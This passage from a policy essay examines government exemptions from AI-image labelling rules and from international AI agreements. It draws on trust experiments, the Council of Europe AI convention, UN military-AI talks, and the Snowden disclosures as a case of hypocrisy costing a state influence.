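Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online discussions with 18 people from the EU and the United States. Half of the participants worried about the power of whoever runs a labelling system and suspected companies would use it to push their own agenda. One said, "I don't know if I necessarily trust a platform to do the right thing". Some thought the law should require labels because they didn't trust voluntary commitments. The participants were mostly thinking of social media companies, but a government that writes the labelling law and exempts itself would invite the same suspicion.

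Participants also said they would lose a lot of trust in an otherwise credible institution if it shared AI images without labels, though some said they would forgive an occasional mistake. With only eighteen participants, the study can't show how common these views are, and people may be wrong about how they would react. The researchers nonetheless advise platforms to apply consistent rules and not to allow exceptions to labelling.

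In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when a respected publisher uses an AI image. They had 2,870 British adults read an article about protests in California, taken from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original agency photograph and others saw a closely matched AI image, each with or without a line saying where it came from. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter.

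The images and labels made almost no difference on average. In every group, between 36.5% and 39.3% of people wanted the newsletter. People's beliefs about the picture predicted their responses much better. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, and they rated the site's quality lower, even if they had seen the real photograph.

This doesn't prove that suspecting an AI image causes people to lose trust, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not people's beliefs about them. Someone who already disliked the site may have been more likely to think it used AI. The experiment is better evidence that people struggle to tell real photographs from AI images. Without a credit line, 47.2% thought the real photograph was AI-generated, slightly more than the 45.8% who thought so about the unlabelled AI image.

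An institution that discloses its use of AI may also lose trust. LeeYouk reports that Schilke and Reimann found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not a rule required the disclosure. Li and Lu found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. This fits what procedural justice theory predicts, that people accept special treatment more readily when they hear a good reason for it.

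An agency therefore has a selfish reason to want an exemption, because a label reduces trust in it immediately, while an unlabelled fake does so only if somebody finds out. How much trust a government loses in that case is still unknown. The White House's altered arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have been a natural case to study, but no published research appears to have measured trust in a government before and after people learned that it had used an altered image. News publishers are an imperfect substitute, because people can't opt out of a government the way they can cancel a newsletter.

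### Labels on state media

Platforms can also label the publisher instead of the picture. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter (now X) have put notices on outlets that a government funds or controls. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) tested such notices on a YouTube video from the Russian state channel RT that contained election misinformation. The notices reduced the video's influence on viewers, but only when they were too prominent to miss.

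*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2022) compared almost 50,000 tweets from Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter started to label state-affiliated outlets in 2020. Users shared the labelled outlets' tweets less as soon as the labels appeared, and the drop lasted, especially for political news. Worsening relations between China and the West that year could also have contributed to the drop.

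If a state broadcaster may publish AI-written news without saying so, an outlet label identifying it as government-controlled could partly make up for the missing AI label by giving readers a reason to check the story. But the outlet label doesn't show whether a particular video is real, and it may make readers doubt true reports too. Both studies also concern foreign state media, and people who support their own government might take the same label as a mark of authority.

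### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that AI can fake a video, an official can dismiss a genuine one as a fake. The benefit a guilty person gets from this doubt is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) describes five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults were shown real political scandals along with invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

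The finding about video may already be out of date, because the data predate tools that let anyone make a convincing video from a short written prompt. The British readers who mistook a real news photograph for an AI image did so without any official telling them it was fake, so a politician who calls genuine footage fake would now be telling many people what they already suspect.

Good labelling could make such denials harder. If viewers could rely on almost every AI video to carry a label, an official who called an unlabelled video fake would have to explain why the label was missing. Every gap in labelling makes that easier to explain. A state exemption is one such gap, though probably not the largest, given how many deepfakes the platforms fail to label. It matters most when people disagree about the government's own footage. If the law lets an army publish AI video without a label, nobody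 can use a missing label as evidence that the army's video of an air strike is real. An honest army therefore has a reason to want the rule to apply to it.

Whoever controls the labels could also attach one to genuine evidence. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which false deepfake labels could make an authentic political speech less credible. In their own study, true posts with human-made images did no worse in the group where a third of those images wrongly carried an AI label, although two such posts per person may have been too few to reveal an effect. The risk is clearer in a system like China's, where a platform can warn without proof that a video is "suspected" of being AI-generated.

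Labelling real content is one way to limit both problems. In Pennycook's research, adding a "Verified" label to some headlines removed the advantage of the unmarked ones, probably because readers no longer took a missing label to mean that a headline had passed a check. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos whose signed origin record supports it. A government could sign its genuine photographs in the same way without revealing anything about its secret uses of AI. The public would then have a reason to doubt an official picture that lacked a signature, as long as the government couldn't also sign its fakes.

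### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test how exempting the state from labelling affects what people believe. Researchers have removed labels from randomly chosen images or from all of them, but not from a government's images in particular, so the evidence on exemptions is indirect.

A direct test could reuse most of the German design, with visible account names for ministries, newspapers and private users. It would need five randomly assigned groups:

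- No image carries a label.
- Every AI image carries a label.
- Every AI image carries a label except the government's, and participants don't know about the exception.
- The labels are the same as in the third group, but participants first read that the law exempts the government.
- Every AI image carries a label except some from private users, equal in number to the government's.

Comparing how much the first and third groups believe the government's AI images would show whether an exemption makes those images more convincing than they would be if nothing were labelled. The fourth group would show whether announcing the exemption removes that advantage. The fifth would show whether any publisher that leaves its images unlabelled gains as much as a government does.

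At the end, the researchers would tell half of each group which government pictures were AI-generated, and then ask everyone how far they trusted the government and the labels. If trust fell further in the third group than in the fourth, secrecy about the exemption would itself be reducing trust. Some participants in the fourth group could also read a reason for the exemption, such as protecting undercover police, to test whether a good reason limits the loss.

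The experiment would have to be large. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated that the gain for unlabelled AI images was 0.012 smaller than the gain for real photographs, with a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the difference itself. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 8,000 people, roughly nine times as many as in their study, and probably more pictures. The experiment would also be hard to run ethically with a real ministry's name, because participants would see fake official statements. An invented country would avoid this, but participants would have no history of trusting or distrusting its government.

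## How exemptions shape international rules

Governments that exempt their security services at home usually want the same freedom under international agreements. They can write an exclusion into a treaty, or keep military AI out of talks on civilian AI. Other countries may adopt similar clauses in their laws. A government may lose influence as a result, because persuading others to follow a rule is hard when its own agencies are exempt.

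### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to give them a way to challenge its decisions. Article 3 sets out whose AI the treaty covers.

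| Whose AI | What a government must do |
|---|---|
| Civilian public bodies, including ordinary police, and companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| All other companies | Address the risks, by applying the convention or by "other appropriate measures" |
| Anyone protecting national security, including contractors | Nothing under the convention, unless the government chooses to apply it |
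| National defence | Nothing, because defence lies outside the convention |

The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report that the drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the organisation's statute, which puts national defence outside its work. The national security exclusion, however, was a new political choice.

That exclusion is broader than the AI Act's because it covers any activities "related to" protecting national security interests, not only those that serve them exclusively. Suppose police scan the crowd at a summit for both terrorists and pickpockets. The AI Act applies because the scan has a second purpose. Under the convention, the government could apply the treaty only to the search for pickpockets, even though the same cameras and software do both searches.

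*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the convention's national security exemption a blanket exemption, but quotes the clause as covering "national interests", which would include trade policy. The explanatory report refers to "national security interests" and adds that exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law. That requirement adds little for the Council of Europe's 46 member states, because the European Convention on Human Rights already binds their security services. "Blanket" is a fair description of the exemption from the AI convention's own duties, such as risk assessment.

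A Council of Europe committee has since adopted a handbook on AI and human rights that covers national security. ECNL, which helped write it, calls it the only policy framework so far that explains how existing rights apply in that area. The handbook is guidance, so a security service can ignore it without breaching the treaty.

### Who wanted which exemption

The United States led the effort to exempt private companies from the treaty. Early drafts applied to both public and private bodies, but negotiators removed this in July 2023, as a comparison of the published versions shows in Stoyanova (2025), *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States proposed that the treaty cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include its companies. Treaties more often let countries opt out, but an opt-in would let a government avoid the embarrassment of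 publicly exempting its companies, according to Bertuzzi (2023), in *EU's AI ambitions at risk*. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The EU wanted companies covered by default but secured only a requirement that each government declare how it will deal with them.

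The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses so that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on its security services. They also thought that democracies should not exempt themselves. The European Commission could not agree, because the member states had just won the AI Act's security exclusion and gave it no mandate to negotiate on the subject. The Americans eventually gave way.

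Outsiders can't easily check Hoxtell's account, because it relies on seven interviews and the Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential. But it fits what the Biden administration did at home in 2024, when it banned its national security agencies from certain uses of AI and published the list.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU, which ratified it on 15 May 2026, isn't a Council of Europe member, so it doesn't count towards the three. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratification for most of November.

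Three signatories have declared how they will treat companies under the convention. The EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply it to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead.

### Separate talks on military AI

The United Nations has kept military AI out of its main texts on the technology. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop it. Both cover only the "non-military domain", as do the scientific panel and the annual dialogue on AI governance that the Assembly created in August 2025.

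The UN resolutions cover "non-military" AI, so they exclude less than the AI Act does. As worded, they apply to a civilian intelligence service that searches phone records, since it is not a military body. This makes little practical difference because the resolutions are not binding.

Diplomats discuss military AI in three other forums, where the great powers have been less cooperative. One is the UN General Assembly, through a series of resolutions on AI in the military domain. The United States voted for one of these in 2024 but against the next one, which passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

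The 2025 resolution did little more than arrange a three-day "informal exchange" of views. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first UN meeting of its kind. It was to produce a factual summary by the UN's disarmament office, not a set of commitments. The American delegation still objected that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

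The second set of talks concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee backed a resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. A year later, more than 100 states went to the convention's review conference in Geneva wanting new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

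The UN arms conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, blames Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well. The parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

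China has said for years that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But it has defined them so narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can switch off once launched, that few armies would want them. A ban on those terms would leave China free to build almost any autonomous weapon it was likely to need.

The third forum is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Its declarations are voluntary. The United States and China endorsed the first, and the United States also endorsed the second. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

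| Forum | Latest outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on civilian AI | A scientific panel and an annual dialogue | Sponsored a 2024 resolution; voted against the panel's membership in 2026 | Sponsored a 2024 resolution |
| UN resolutions on military AI | One informal exchange, June 2026 | For in 2024, against in 2025 | Neither against nor abstaining in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons talks | No treaty mandate; talks until 2028 | Opposed a treaty mandate | Supports a ban on a very narrow class |
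| REAIM summits | Voluntary declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed in 2023 and 2024, not in 2026 | Endorsed in 2023 only |

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin conclude in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025. The number of meetings did grow, but the commitments have weakened, at least from the two countries that build the most capable models.

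Separate talks also leave a gap when the same technology has civilian and military uses. A company may sell one language model to a hospital, a police force and an air force. Negotiators on civilian AI leave the air force's use to the military talks, but negotiators on autonomous weapons cover that use only if the model helps to select and attack targets. Neither group covers an air force that uses the model to compile files on foreign journalists. Only the voluntary REAIM declarations and the UN's informal exchanges are broad enough to include this use.

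### Similar clauses in national laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. A presidential decree specifies which systems qualify. This exemption is narrower than the EU AI Act's in two ways. The EU exemption covers an army's use of a commercial translation program, but South Korea's doesn't seem to, because the program wasn't developed solely for defence. The decree also requires the government to define the exempt systems in advance, whereas the EU AI Act largely leaves each agency to decide whether its systems are exempt.

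Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, excludes AI activities that serve only defence, security and cryptography. The word "only" resembles the EU's "exclusively", but "security" may cover more in Vietnam, because the Ministry of Public Security runs both the ordinary police and the security service. This means it can more easily describe a crime database as a security system.

Similar wording doesn't prove that these countries copied the EU. Governments excluded defence from other laws and treaties long before AI, as the Council of Europe's statute shows, and defence ministries have their own reasons to ask for such clauses. The evidence of imitation is stronger for the convention. According to EU Monitor, the Commission's proposal to ratify the treaty set its exclusion alongside the AI Act's, and Hoxtell reports that the Commission had insisted on following the AI Act.

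Imitation of the EU is probably not the main cause of similar exemptions elsewhere, because other countries mostly haven't copied the EU's duties along with its exclusions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other places that have no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and none of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

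Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI systems can do. Lawmakers can easily exempt the police or the army from a ban on a particular use. Exempting them from a limit on what a model can do is harder, because the limit takes effect before anyone knows who the customer will be. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models already work partly in this way.

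### Does hypocrisy cost influence?

The political scientist Martha Finnemore set out the main theory in a 2009 article on American power. A dominant country can't force everyone to obey all the time, so it relies on others accepting its leadership as legitimate. It earns that acceptance by promoting general rules and building institutions around them. But those rules sometimes conflict with its interests, and when it breaks them it looks hypocritical. Finnemore thinks some hypocrisy is unavoidable and some is harmless. Allies often overlook it because they benefit from the rules too. It does damage when it becomes so frequent or blatant that they can no longer overlook it.

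By her definition, hypocrisy involves acting against one's proclaimed values when alternatives exist, and probably trying to deceive others about the mismatch. A published exemption such as Article 2(3) of the AI Act doesn't fit the deception part well, because anyone can read it. The charge of hypocrisy fits better when politicians don't mention the exemption. For example, a European minister who tells a foreign audience that the EU has banned live face recognition in public is hiding the exceptions for police and the exclusion for intelligence services.

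Henry Farrell and Finnemore applied the theory to leaks in a 2013 article in Foreign Affairs. They argued that other governments already suspected much of what Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked, and that the leaks mattered mainly because they made it impossible to deny. An allied leader who had quietly tolerated American spying now had to respond to angry voters. Farrell and Finnemore concluded that the United States would have to bring its conduct closer to its rhetoric or tone down the rhetoric. Critics replied that governments cooperate with Washington because it is in their interest, and would continue to do so.

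Experiments offer some support for the theory. In a 2024 article in International Organization, Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested "whataboutism", in which a government answers criticism by pointing to the critic's own misdeeds. They told American participants about US criticism of another country and that country's reply. The reply reduced support for the American position, especially when it cited a recent misdeed similar to the one the United States was criticising. It hardly mattered which country replied, and American rebuttals did little to restore that support.

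AI exemptions seem well suited to this kind of reply because they offer a current and close comparison. If the EU criticised another government for scanning protesters' faces, that government could point out that European intelligence services can do the same outside the AI Act. But Chow and Levin measured how Americans judged their own government's policy. Foreign publics might react more strongly, because they have less loyalty to the accused country, or more weakly, because they expected no better. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI rules.

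### The Snowden disclosures

In January 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made "internet freedom" a theme of American foreign policy. She criticised governments that censored the internet or spied on dissidents, and the State Department funded software to help people get around such controls. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Snowden had taken from the NSA. The documents showed that the agency was collecting foreigners' communications on a huge scale, partly under Section 702.

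The disclosures hurt America's reputation for respecting personal freedoms much more than its overall reputation. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, people in 22 of 36 countries had become significantly less likely to believe that the US government respected its citizens' personal freedoms, with falls of 20 percentage points or more in six countries. Yet overall opinion of the United States changed little in most places. People apparently stopped believing the claim that the disclosures had contradicted but kept their other reasons for liking or disliking the country.

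Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington over US surveillance. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age. The United States joined the consensus on it in December 2013, but only after negotiators had softened the passage on surveillance abroad. Even so, the United States had lost control of the agenda, because it was now negotiating over criticism of its own conduct after telling other countries how to treat internet users.

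The most damaging exemption was in Safe Harbour, which from 2000 allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. The exemption overrode those principles whenever American national security required it. After the Snowden disclosures, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained about Facebook's transfers. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, which thousands of companies had relied on, partly because of the exemption. The court also struck down its replacement in 2020. President Biden then set new limits on signals intelligence and created a review court for complaints from abroad.

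A security exemption that other governments had accepted for 13 years became a liability once the public knew how agencies were using it. This change required a leak, a determined complainant and a court with the power to stop the data transfers. AI exemptions rarely meet the last condition, because few foreign courts can block anything an exempt agency needs.

The case is weaker evidence that hypocrisy ruined the internet freedom campaign. China and Russia had rejected the campaign from the start, so the disclosures gave them a better argument but no new motive. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that support internet freedom, kept gaining members after 2013. The NSA's programmes were also secret, so under Finnemore's theory they should have reduced US influence more than a published exemption would.

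### Exemptions as the price of agreement

Many negotiators see exemptions as necessary to get powerful countries to sign. On this view, a treaty with gaps that the United States joins does more good than a strict one it ignores. Several EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, argued during the Council of Europe talks that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text, according to Hoxtell. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* attributes the compromise on companies to the need to keep the United States, Canada and Japan on board.

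The compromise on companies has so far led the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain to sign the treaty, but none of them has ratified it. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. If that is right, the EU weakened the treaty to suit a country that probably won't join it, though the other three may still ratify.

There is a stronger case that the security exclusion was a worthwhile concession, but it was made to the EU. Without it, the Commission had no mandate to agree, and the treaty would now lack its only ratification. This complicates the usual argument, because the United States, the leading military power, was willing to accept limits on its security agencies that European governments would not accept for their own. But that was the Biden administration's position. President Trump has since withdrawn the Biden-era list of banned uses, so he would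 probably have opposed the same limits.

The UN resolutions better fit the theory that exempting the military helps win states' agreement to other rules. The United States and China each sponsored a resolution that left out military AI, and everyone accepted both, but the United States voted against holding even three days of talks on military AI. The civilian resolutions were easy to agree on because they impose no obligations, so they don't show that exempting the military would persuade either country to accept binding rules on anything else.

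States that want strict rules can also go ahead without the great powers. In 1997 a group of mostly smaller countries negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the consensus process that had blocked them. More than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and use of the weapon fell sharply. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same now that the Geneva talks have failed to produce a mandate. But the states that face the greatest threat are the most likely to leave such a ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia had kept.
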